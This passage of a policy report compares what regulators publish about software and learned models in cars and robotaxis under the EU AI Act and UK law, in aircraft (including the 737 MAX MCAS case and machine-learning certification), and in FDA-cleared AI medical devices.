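The first is a technical file. It must explain the system's general logic and main design choices, how its software components fit together, what data the company trained it on, and how the company tested it, with signed and dated test reports. The file covers nearly all of the architecture and most of the evaluation. The company keeps it for ten years and shows it to authorities on request, and the Act requires the authorities to keep it confidential.

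The company must also write instructions for the organisations that use the system, explaining its purpose, accuracy and known limits, and how people should supervise it. A hospital would receive the instructions for a diagnostic system, but its patients have no general right to them.

The EU database will be public for most of the systems it covers. Anyone will be able to look up a system's company, purpose, instructions, and the countries where it is available. Each entry must also include a short description of the system's inputs and "operating logic". For a robotaxi, that could mean naming the sensors, the kind of model, and any independent safety check.

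Companies do not have to register robotaxis in the database, however. It covers uses that the Act lists separately, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a car or a medical device, are not included.

Cars are also exempt from nearly all the Act's other duties. The Act divides product laws into two groups. Its requirements apply directly to products in the first group, which includes medical devices. The second group includes cars, aircraft, trains and ships, which specialised authorities already approve. For these, the Commission only has to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules for the sector. Those requirements include the technical file and the instructions but not registration, which is in a different part of the Act. Future vehicle rules could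 therefore require the confidential technical file without requiring public registration.

In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the AI Act's main duties. They also agreed that the Act would not apply directly to machinery, and that the Commission could instead add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. The confidential technical file under that regulation therefore remains the main record of a factory robot's design.

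Medical devices are in the first group. A device with an AI component is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Its manufacturer can combine the documents required by the AI Act and medical device law in one file. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the second group, which would put them in much the same position as cars.

| System | Do the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly? | From when | Entry in the AI Act's public database |
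|---|---|---|---|
| Software for screening job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Medical device that needs independent assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Factory or home robot, as machinery | No, through the Machinery Regulation | Depends on new rules | No |
| Car or robotaxi | No, through vehicle approval law | Depends on new rules | No |

From December 2027, a rejected job applicant will be able to look up an entry describing the software that screened the application, but a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi will find no such entry for the software that drove it.

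### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain is no longer bound by EU vehicle law and has written its own for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself legally and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

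The Act requires the government to keep a public register of authorised vehicles, monitor how they perform on the road, and publish its conclusions every year on whether they meet the standard. But the annual report could cover all the vehicles together, and the government does not have to publish a company's safety case or test results. The register does not have to include the kind of AI model a vehicle uses.

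Investigations under the British Act could reveal more. The Act provides for inspectors who examine incidents involving authorised vehicles in order to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. They can demand information from companies, and their reports are meant for publication. If a car drove into a closed lane, an inspector could find out which part of the software had failed and publish the finding. The inspectors could not investigate crashes involving Level 2 systems like Tesla's, because their powers cover only self-driving vehicles. ETSC wants similar independent investigations in the EU, which has no equivalent of the US NTSB.

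Most of this system is not yet operating, because the main parts of the Act depend on detailed regulations. The government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it decided to bring forward the permit scheme for driverless taxi and bus-like services so that pilots could begin from spring 2026. Permit holders must publish reports on their services, including how they meet the needs of older and disabled passengers. The pilots could therefore carry passengers before the register, the annual safety reports and the inspectors exist.

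## What aviation regulators and accident investigators publish

Britain's planned inspectors for self-driving cars resemble air accident investigators, and people who want more openness from carmakers often cite aviation as a model. Aviation is a good model for disclosure after a serious crash, when the public can often read hundreds of pages on what the aircraft did and why. But very little is public before a crash about the software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces, because nearly all the evidence goes to the regulator in confidence.

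### What the regulator sees

Unlike a US carmaker, an aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator to certify its design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues this type certificate in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues it in the EU. For software, both accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard known in Europe as ED-12C.

Before writing airliner software, such as a program that limits how far the plane can raise its nose, engineers work out the worst thing a failure could cause and give the software a matching level. The levels are catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) and no safety effect (E). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and Level D software 26.

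The company then writes a certification plan, which describes the system, the software's structure and level, and how the company will show that it complies. Engineers write requirements in words, break them into more detailed ones and write code to match. They must be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and each requirement forward to a test. At Level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the software acts only when the nose is too high and the wing flaps are up, testers must show that changing only the flap condition changes the outcome, and that changing only the nose condition does too.

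FAA staff, or company employees authorised to act for the FAA, typically check this work in four audits, which cover the plans, the development, the tests and the finished product. The company has to submit at least three documents: the plan, an index that identifies the exact software version, and a summary of what the company did and where it departed from the plan. The code and test records usually stay with the company, where auditors can read them. An outsider can buy DO-178C but can't normally see the evidence that a particular aircraft meets it.

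### What the public can read before a crash

Anyone can download an aircraft's type certificate data sheet. It lists the engines, the weight and speed limits, and the rules the design had to meet, including any exemptions. It doesn't describe how the flight software works.

The FAA reveals more in special conditions, which it writes when a design has a novel feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover. It publishes them in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It wrote special conditions for a flight-control function on the Airbus A350-900, which it certified in November 2014. The function limits the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, because the wing stalls and loses lift if that angle gets too large. The existing rules relied on test pilots stalling the aircraft to measure its stall speed, which they can't do on an A350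 while the function is working.

The special condition states that the function acts directly and automatically on the flight controls, and that a related function adds engine thrust when the angle of attack passes a set value. It also sets out replacement tests in which pilots must pull the control all the way back, in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns, and show that the aircraft stays controllable. The function must work in gusts and with ice on the wings, and its reliability must satisfy the general rule on system failures.

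The document describes what the function does, what it can override, and some of the tests it had to pass. It omits how many sensors measure the angle, what the software does if they disagree, the angle at which it activates, and the test results. It still gives outsiders more information than any US rule requires for a car's steering software.

EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for neural networks, is much less informative. It is three pages long and amends the rules for small aeroplanes. It mentions that a proposal to embed a neural network came up in "recent certification projects", but doesn't name the company, the aircraft or the task. It only requires the applicant to meet the relevant objectives in a separate EASA guidance paper. That paper is public, so anyone can find out what questions the applicant had to answer, but not the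 answers.

The FAA settles many difficult questions in issue papers, which record how the agency and the applicant have agreed to handle them. The FAA doesn't normally publish these papers, because they can contain proprietary information. EASA has a similar document called a certification review item.

### What an investigation makes public

The international rules for investigating air accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The country where the crash happened usually leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can take part. The aim is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The lead country must produce a preliminary report within 30 days and publish its final report, within a year if possible.

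How well publication works depends on the country leading the investigation. Indonesia published its final report on the October 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX off its coast within a year, while Ethiopia did not publish its final report on the March 2019 crash of another 737 MAX there until December 2022. The NTSB, which took part in the Ethiopian investigation on behalf of the United States, thought the report did not say enough about the crew's response and published its objections itself.

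In its own investigations, the NTSB also opens a public docket. This is an online file of factual reports, interview transcripts, photographs and flight data, usually available before the final report. The docket lets outsiders check the NTSB's conclusions against the evidence, which they can't do with the Dutch approval of Tesla's system. (The NTSB followed the same practice after a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018.)

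Companies that help with an NTSB investigation may not release what they learn from it until the NTSB opens the public docket. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In June, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative material after a Boeing executive discussed the case with journalists. In August, the NTSB opened the docket, releasing thousands of pages that included interviews with Boeing factory workers.

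US law also bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit sound or video recordings, although it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Pilots accepted microphones in their workplace on the understanding that nobody would broadcast their last words. A transcript gives outsiders most of what they need to understand the crew's decisions, but it leaves out tone of voice and faint background noise. The NTSB may publish a trade secret when necessary to protect health and safety, normally after hearing the company's objections.

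### Why voluntary reports are confidential

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA responded with a national programme for reporting such mistakes, but many pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the reports. Staff at its Aviation Safety Reporting System remove identifying details, then put many of the reports in a database anyone can search. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. Airlines run other reporting programmes with their unions and the FAA, and federal law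 protects much of that material from public records requests.

The argument for confidentiality is that investigators would not otherwise get the information. A radar track can show that an aircraft flew too low, but only the pilot can explain that the chart was confusing, and a pilot who expects to be punished or see the story in a newspaper will probably not report it. Near misses are also far more common than crashes, so investigators can learn from them before a fatal accident happens.

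This is a good reason to protect a pilot's report. It applies to manufacturers only when they volunteer information to the regulator, because Boeing, like Tesla in the Netherlands, can't get approval without handing over the required evidence.

Confidential data can also go unused. An army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. In its preliminary report, the NTSB used voluntary reports and FAA data to show that helicopters near the airport had triggered at least one collision avoidance alert a month in airliners between 2011 and 2024. Between October 2021 and December 2024, an airliner and a helicopter came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times. Publishing these totals before the crash would not have identified any pilot, and local officials or journalists could have asked why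 the helicopter route was still open.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both involved conventional software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It did so without a command from the pilots.

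Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the force of the manoeuvre were high. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the force condition. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the trim and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could activate again.

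On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, one sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and this happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

The pilots had almost certainly never heard of MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave the function out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Brazil's regulator, however, included MCAS in a published list of differences between the MAX and older 737s, so the function's existence was not a trade secret.

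The US transport department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the staff who set training requirements did not. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training staff about the change. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. A House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test.

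These are failures to tell the regulator, and they could have been fixed without publishing anything. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded in 2019 that fully informed FAA staff would probably have required an issue paper on MCAS. The panel thought this paper would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. The paper might therefore have prevented both crashes, even though it would not have been published.

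Telling the pilots would have helped too, but perhaps not enough. Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines about the problem before the Ethiopian flight. The crew used the cutoff switches, as the warning recommended, but couldn't move the stabiliser by hand at that speed and turned its electric power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

The clearest failure to tell the public was the FAA's, between the two MAX crashes. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Passengers learned of the estimate a year later, when the House committee released it. If the FAA had published it at once, some passengers would surely have refused to board a MAX, and airlines and foreign regulators would have had to explain why it was still flying.

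Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Applicants for large aircraft must now give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path or operates a critical control without a command from the crew. They also have to disclose:

- any failure they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic results, with the safety assessment;
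- any poor handling quality that the aircraft needs software to correct;
- any new finding or design change that would materially alter what they have already told the FAA.

A company that knowingly breaks these duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The flight manual must describe such systems and give the procedures for pilots to follow if the systems fail. These requirements would have covered MCAS. But the Act requires disclosure to the FAA and pilots, and gives the public no right to read the safety assessment.

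The FAA published a lot about the repaired MCAS before the MAX returned to service in November 2020. The new software compares both sensors, shuts MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, and normally activates it only once for each high reading. The A350 special condition lacks details of this kind, and publishing them doesn't seem to have harmed Boeing. The FAA did not publish the test evidence. Flyers Rights, a passenger group, sued for the documents behind the FAA's decision so that independent experts could examine them, but in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the FAA could withhold them as confidential commercial information.

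### How the rules treat learned models

MCAS was ordinary code, and an engineer who had its requirements could have seen that it relied on one sensor. A neural network is harder to check. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that a network may have thousands of weights that nobody can trace to a requirement, so it lacks the traceability from requirement to code that DO-178C relies on. The usual coverage tests also stop working. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that nearly every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about what the network will do with the next image.

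The FAA separates "learned" models, which stay fixed once they are in the aircraft, from "learning" ones, which keep changing in use. It expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned models, although engineers will need new methods to show that they comply. Learning models might need new rules, because nobody can test every version. For now the agency works project by project through issue papers, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA also planned a policy statement asking applicants to tell the agency about any use of AI early in development.

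This approach lets the agency learn from real products, but much of what it learns goes into documents that outsiders don't normally see. A second company with a similar network may have to work out the same questions on its own.

Under EASA's initial general guidance, an applicant must describe the conditions the model will work in, show that the training data represent them, test the model on separate data, and estimate how much worse it could perform on new inputs than in tests. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none at Levels A or B. That would almost certainly rule out using a model for an A350-style function that limits the angle of attack.

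EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. EASA says they respond to the EU AI Act, which leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law, as it leaves cars to vehicle law. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal bars safety-related systems from learning in operation and would require organisations to keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released draft guidance, which it says adds coverage of reinforcement learning and looks at advanced automation.

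The proposal includes transparency, which EASA (2026) describes as information for "users, organisations and authorities". This list does not mention passengers or independent researchers. A pilot might learn when a model is unreliable, and an inspector might see the test results.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems must be "open to scrutiny" and accessible after a failure. It also wants strict limits on how companies use the data pilots generate. The two demands are compatible because investigators can examine how a model works without anyone publishing a recording of a crew.

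Both regulators are waiting for a technical standard for developing systems that use machine learning. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, has been working on it since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. In December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A separate paper on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

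The drafting has been fairly open. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited non-members to register, read the draft and comment. Outsiders could therefore influence what evidence companies must produce, but without seeing the evidence for a particular aircraft.

The table shows what the public could expect to learn about a learned model under current practice.

| Document | Public? | What it could reveal about the model |
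|---|---|---|
| Type certificate data sheet | Yes | The rules that applied, not the design |
| Special condition | Yes | Sometimes the function and required tests; sometimes only that a neural network is involved |
| Technical standard | Yes, usually for a fee | The kind of evidence any applicant must produce |
| Certification plan and summary | No | Design, software level and how the company showed compliance |
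| Issue paper or certification review item | Not normally | The agreed way to show that the model is safe |
| Training data and test records | No | What the model learned from and how often it failed |
| Accident report and docket | Yes, after an accident | Whatever investigators found relevant |

### Learned models in certified aircraft

As of late 2026, no certified civil aircraft appears to use a neural network in a function whose failure could be catastrophic. The pilots' association AOPA reported in October 2025 that no regulator had certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

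The system most likely to be approved first was PilotEye, which uses a neural network to spot other aircraft in camera images and alert the pilot. The Swiss company Daedalean developed it with Avidyne, an American maker of cockpit equipment. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025. AIN (2025) reported that by June 2025 the FAA and EASA had completed two of the four audits, and that the company expected approval by the end of the year. The target for PilotEye is Level C, two steps below the most critical level, and the system doesn't steer the aircraft.

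Collision avoidance comes closest to an exception. The FAA says that machine learning produced the risk models in ACAS X, a newer standard for the systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. Many engineers would call the method optimisation, because a computer works out the best advice for a huge number of simulated encounters and stores the results in fixed tables. The published standard includes the logic, so an outsider who buys it can study how the system chooses its advice. Manufacturers need to share this logic because two aircraft on a collision course must make compatible moves, even if different companies built their equipment.

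Collins Aerospace has gone through the FAA's process with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the advice, and the software is at Level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues write in a conference paper that Collins gave the FAA an overview of the network's design, operating conditions, training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how the network could meet the rules. This approval is a step towards using the network in service, but it doesn't show that any airline uses it. Outsiders can read about the arrangement because a Collins engineer helped write the conference paper.

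## What medical device regulators publish about AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, posts a summary of the evidence for most of the devices it allows onto the market, so outsiders can often read how a learned model performed in tests. NHTSA, RDW and the FAA don't routinely publish anything similar. But companies write most of the FDA summaries themselves, and many summaries leave out the kind of model, the test results or both.

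### One device from submission to public record

In September 2025 the Israeli company Aidoc asked the FDA to clear software that checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for eleven urgent problems, such as appendicitis, a blocked bowel or an injured spleen. When the software detects a possible problem, it alerts a specialist, who can open that scan sooner. A radiologist still reads every scan. The FDA's online entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), gives the clearance date as 7 January 2026 and links to Aidoc's summary. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2026) reproduces the summary in full.

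The company has to give the FDA a detailed description of the algorithm in software of this kind, including its inputs, outputs, limitations and every major component. The public gets much less detail. Aidoc describes the model as a "locked artificial intelligence algorithm fine tuned from a foundation model". "Locked" means that the model doesn't keep learning in use. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Aidoc's only statement about the training data is that the company used labelled "images of the pathology".

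The account of the test is much fuller. Aidoc ran the software on 1,769 scans from six US sites, and three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. Sensitivity, the share of scans with a problem that the software flagged, ranged from 94% for obstructive kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injuries. Specificity, the share of scans without the problem that it did not flag, ranged from 95.7% for abscesses to 99.3% for kidney injuries and large bowel obstructions.

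| Item | In the public summary | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model type | Locked, fine-tuned from a foundation model | Kind of network, size, what the foundation model learned from |
| Training data | Labelled images of each problem | Number of scans and patients, hospitals, countries |
| Test set | Number of scans and sites; patients' age and sex; scanner makers | Names of the sites; patients' race or ethnicity |
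| Results | Sensitivity and specificity for each problem, with margins of error | Results by age, sex or scanner maker |
| Software version | Nothing | Version number |
| Effect on care | Average time from scan to alert | Whether doctors treated patients sooner, or patients did better |

An outsider can use the published figures to estimate how many of the software's alerts would be false in a hospital. About half the test scans for each problem showed that problem, far more than a hospital would normally see. If 20 out of 1,000 scans in a hospital showed an abscess, then at the published rates the software would flag 19 of them, along with about 42 of the other 980, so roughly two in three abscess alerts would be false. A hospital may find that acceptable for a tool that only changes the order in which doctors look at scans.

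Other details make the results harder to apply to a particular hospital. Aidoc writes that the test scans were "distinct in time or center" from the training scans, so one hospital could have supplied both, at different dates. A model often does better on scans from a hospital that supplied some of its training data. Aidoc also tested four alternative settings. The software catches 96% of obstructive kidney stones at the most sensitive setting and 88% at the most specific, where it misses three times as many. A patient can't find out from the public record which setting a hospital uses.

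In the summary's conclusion, Aidoc also describes its new tool and the older one it used for comparison as intended for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, but neither is. Aidoc probably copied the sentence from another submission, and nobody removed it before the summary went online.

### Three routes to market

Aidoc used the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For this comparison device, called the predicate, Aidoc chose its own software for detecting a tear in the wall of the aorta. The new tool looks for eleven problems and takes 45 seconds on average to send an alert, compared with 10.7 seconds for the old one. Aidoc argued that the two tools have the same purpose and technology and that both save time, and the FDA agreed.

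A company can replace the 510(k) summary with a short statement promising to send safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing. Few makers of AI devices seem to do this. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed summaries for 1,227 of 1,247 AI-enabled devices.

The De Novo route is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The FDA writes the decision summary itself and sets rules for the new device category. Later devices can use the first one as a predicate. In 2018 the FDA created the category that Aidoc's tool belongs to when it authorized Viz.ai's stroke detection software.

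Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices, such as many implants. The company has to show that its device is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies, and can't rely on a comparison with an older product. The FDA publishes a Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data, which is usually much more detailed than a 510(k) summary.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The table uses IntuitionLabs' count of entries by route.

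| Route | What the company has to show | Main public document | Who writes it | Entries on the AI list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a device on the market | 510(k) summary | The company | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | Acceptable risk for a new kind of device | Decision summary | The FDA | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself | Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data | The FDA, usually from the company's draft | 21 (1.3%) |

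The most detailed documents cover the fewest devices. Even the 510(k) summaries exist only because the FDA requires a 510(k). The agency recently denied a petition to exempt software that helps radiologists detect disease. If it had granted the petition, makers of this software would no longer have produced public summaries, because exempt devices don't need a 510(k).

### The list of AI-enabled devices

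Each entry on the FDA's list gives the date of the decision, the submission number, the device, the company, the medical specialty and a product code. The list has no column for the kind of model. The submission number links to the agency's database, where a reader can open the summary.

FDA warns that the list on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* isn't comprehensive. Its staff identify devices mainly by AI-related terms in their public summaries or by their classification. A company that leaves those terms out of its summary may therefore keep its device off the list, intentionally or not.

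The FDA has also promised to "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that use foundation models, and encourages companies to put this information in their summaries. The list does not appear to have such a tag yet. To find these devices, a reader would have to open the summaries one by one, and might still miss some. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* found that regulatory language often obscures the use of these models. In December 2024, for example, the FDA cleared an Aidoc tool for detecting rib fractures, and Aidoc later announced it as the first clearance based on its foundation model.

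In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. The FDA asked how companies should test these devices before release and monitor them afterwards, and also asked about foundation models. The comment period closed on 19 October.

Many health applications will never appear on the list. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates only a subset of them as medical devices. Hospitals also use AI for administrative and financial work. A program that schedules appointments, for example, wouldn't normally need a 510(k), so the FDA would have no summary to publish.

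### How much the summaries contain

Aidoc's summary is far more informative than most. In 2025 researchers published scores for 1,012 summaries of AI-enabled devices, covering decisions up to December 2024. They checked each summary for 17 kinds of information about how the company developed the model and how well it performed. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the devices had no reported clinical study, and more than half had no reported performance figure.

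Other researchers read the documents for all 691 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only 24% of the summaries gave a sensitivity and 22% a specificity. More than half left out the sample size, and 95.5% left out the demographic make-up of the patients. Just six devices had data from a randomised trial. (The researchers give this as 1.6%, but that is a share of the 368 devices with a reported study design. It is 0.9% of all 691.)

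In that study, the share of summaries that reported on differences between groups of patients rose from 3% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19% for those cleared from 2021 on. But the share that reported the results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues examined what companies disclose about the model itself. Of the summaries for 1,016 devices, 15.6% had no detail about AI, 28.6% had only basic terms, and 55.8% counted as giving specific information about the algorithm. The last figure overstates how much outsiders learn about the architecture, because a summary qualified if it mentioned "machine learning", "deep learning" or "convolutional neural networks". The first two terms cover thousands of very different designs, and a reader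 can learn much about how the model works only from the third, which is a type of network that scans an image for local patterns.

Companies have become more open about where they test. Li and colleagues used a language model to extract details from the 1,227 summaries, after checking its answers against human readers' answers. The share that described tests at more than one site rose from about 20% to over 50%. The share that described prospective tests, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the data, stayed at around 10%. Most companies test on old scans, as Aidoc did. Such tests are a reasonable way to measure whether software can recognise an abscess, but they can't show whether doctors respond to the alerts.

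Evidence that patients benefit is rarer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and medical journals for every AI-enabled device authorised up to 5 December 2025. He could link 34 to registered prospective trials, and only three to research on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. He found peer-reviewed publications for just 12 devices (0.9%), while the study of the 691 earlier devices found them for 39%. Such a large gap must come mostly from differences in how the two studies searched and what they counted, so neither figure should be quoted without its method.

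A low score means that a company disclosed little, and the device may still be safe. The FDA notes that the summaries leave out most of the information in an application, so its reviewers may have seen a thorough test that was never published. But a hospital choosing between two products can't compare them on unpublished evidence.

### The model card

The FDA has drafted a partial remedy. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance from January 2025, recommends what companies should submit about devices with AI. It includes an example of a model card, a short, standard summary of a model's purpose, how the developers built it, what data they used, how well it performed and where it may fail. A second example shows a complete 510(k) summary with a model card inside it. Because 510(k) summaries are public, anyone could read the card.

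A good card would have filled several gaps in Aidoc's summary, such as the size and origin of the training data. A standard format would also help readers compare products. Currently, one company may describe its tests over several pages and another in a few sentences.

The FDA appears not to have finalised the guidance. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the agency's log of device news, lists no final version between late May and 24 September 2026. Even final guidance would only make recommendations, so companies could leave the card out. After the FDA issued earlier advice, its 2021 principles for good machine learning practice, the average score on the 17-point scale rose by only 0.88 points, and some of that rise might have happened anyway.

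### Change plans

A summary describes the device that the FDA reviewed, but the company may later change the model. A major change normally needs a new 510(k), which produces a new public summary. For smaller changes, the company decides that no submission is necessary and records its reasons internally.

A company can also get changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Suppose it wants its software to work with a new make of CT scanner. In its original application, it describes this change, how it will collect new scans and retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later retrain the model and, if the new version passes the tests, release it without another submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies have to make the changes exactly as planned.

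Changing a model without a new 510(k) submission is good for patients if it gets a better model to hospitals sooner. But the FDA doesn't publish a new summary for the changed model, so the original summary stays online and the public may never see the test results for the version in use.

Few devices have such plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The public documents listed the planned changes for 90% of these plans, described the testing method for 83%, and for 74% explained how the company would notify users, most often by revising the label or instructions. A radiologist might see such a notice, but a patient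 or researcher probably wouldn't.

The FDA's database does at least have a field for whether it authorised a plan. For Aidoc's tool the answer is no.

### What MAUDE can and can't show

The FDA's MAUDE database is the main public record of problems with medical devices after they go on sale. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Anyone can search the reports, which include the device, the type of event, codes for the problem and a written account.

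Outsiders can learn through MAUDE about problems they would otherwise never hear about, but they can't work out how often a device fails, because nobody records how many times hospitals have used the device. By November 2024, MAUDE held 489 reports on the 691 devices cleared up to July 2023, and all of them concerned 36 devices. The reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may have worked well, or their users may not have noticed or reported faults.

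Faults in a learned model are especially easy to miss. Suppose Aidoc's software fails to flag an abscess. The scan stays in the normal queue, and a radiologist finds the abscess two hours later, perhaps without wondering why there was no alert. A radiologist who did notice might not call it a malfunction, since the company's test found that the software misses about one abscess in twenty. A hospital would have to compare alerts with final diagnoses over hundreds of scans to discover that the miss rate had risen to, say, one in five.

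Many reports on AI-enabled devices have nothing to do with AI, so counting them all as AI failures would be a serious mistake. In the 1,841 reports that Li and colleagues analysed, manufacturers' second most common problem code was "Poor quality image". Most of those reports came from one ultrasound system, and the written accounts described faulty probes. In another report, a stroke patient who could not speak stopped breathing during an MRI scan and died. The equipment around her head and the position of a camera had made it hard for staff to notice her distress.

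The codes can also be wrong. The manufacturer had classed the MRI case as an injury, but all four of Li and colleagues' human reviewers agreed that it should have been classed as a death, and that three reports filed as deaths should have been classed as malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a review of reports on about 950 devices, concludes that the current system is inadequate for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective.

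Recalls are rarer but usually more specific. Of the 691 devices, 40 had recalls, mostly because of software. One recall was for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment, a kind of fault that MAUDE tends to miss. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that recalls tended to come soon after clearance and mostly involved devices without clinical validation. This doesn't prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls, but it gives hospitals a good reason to check the summary for a clinical study before they buy a device.

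### A surgical robot

PROCEPT BioRobotics, a Californian company, makes a robot that removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon marks the tissue on an ultrasound image, and the robot moves the jet according to that plan. The first version, AquaBeam, went through the FDA's De Novo route in 2017, with a randomised trial of 181 patients that compared it with standard surgery. In 2024 the FDA cleared a successor, HYDROS, through the 510(k) route. HYDROS uses AI to help plan the treatment.

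The trial is good evidence about the water jet, but surgeons made the plans it tested without this AI, so it can't show whether AI-assisted plans are as good. To judge those plans, an outsider would need separate test results for the planning software, such as how often surgeons had to correct the boundary it proposed.

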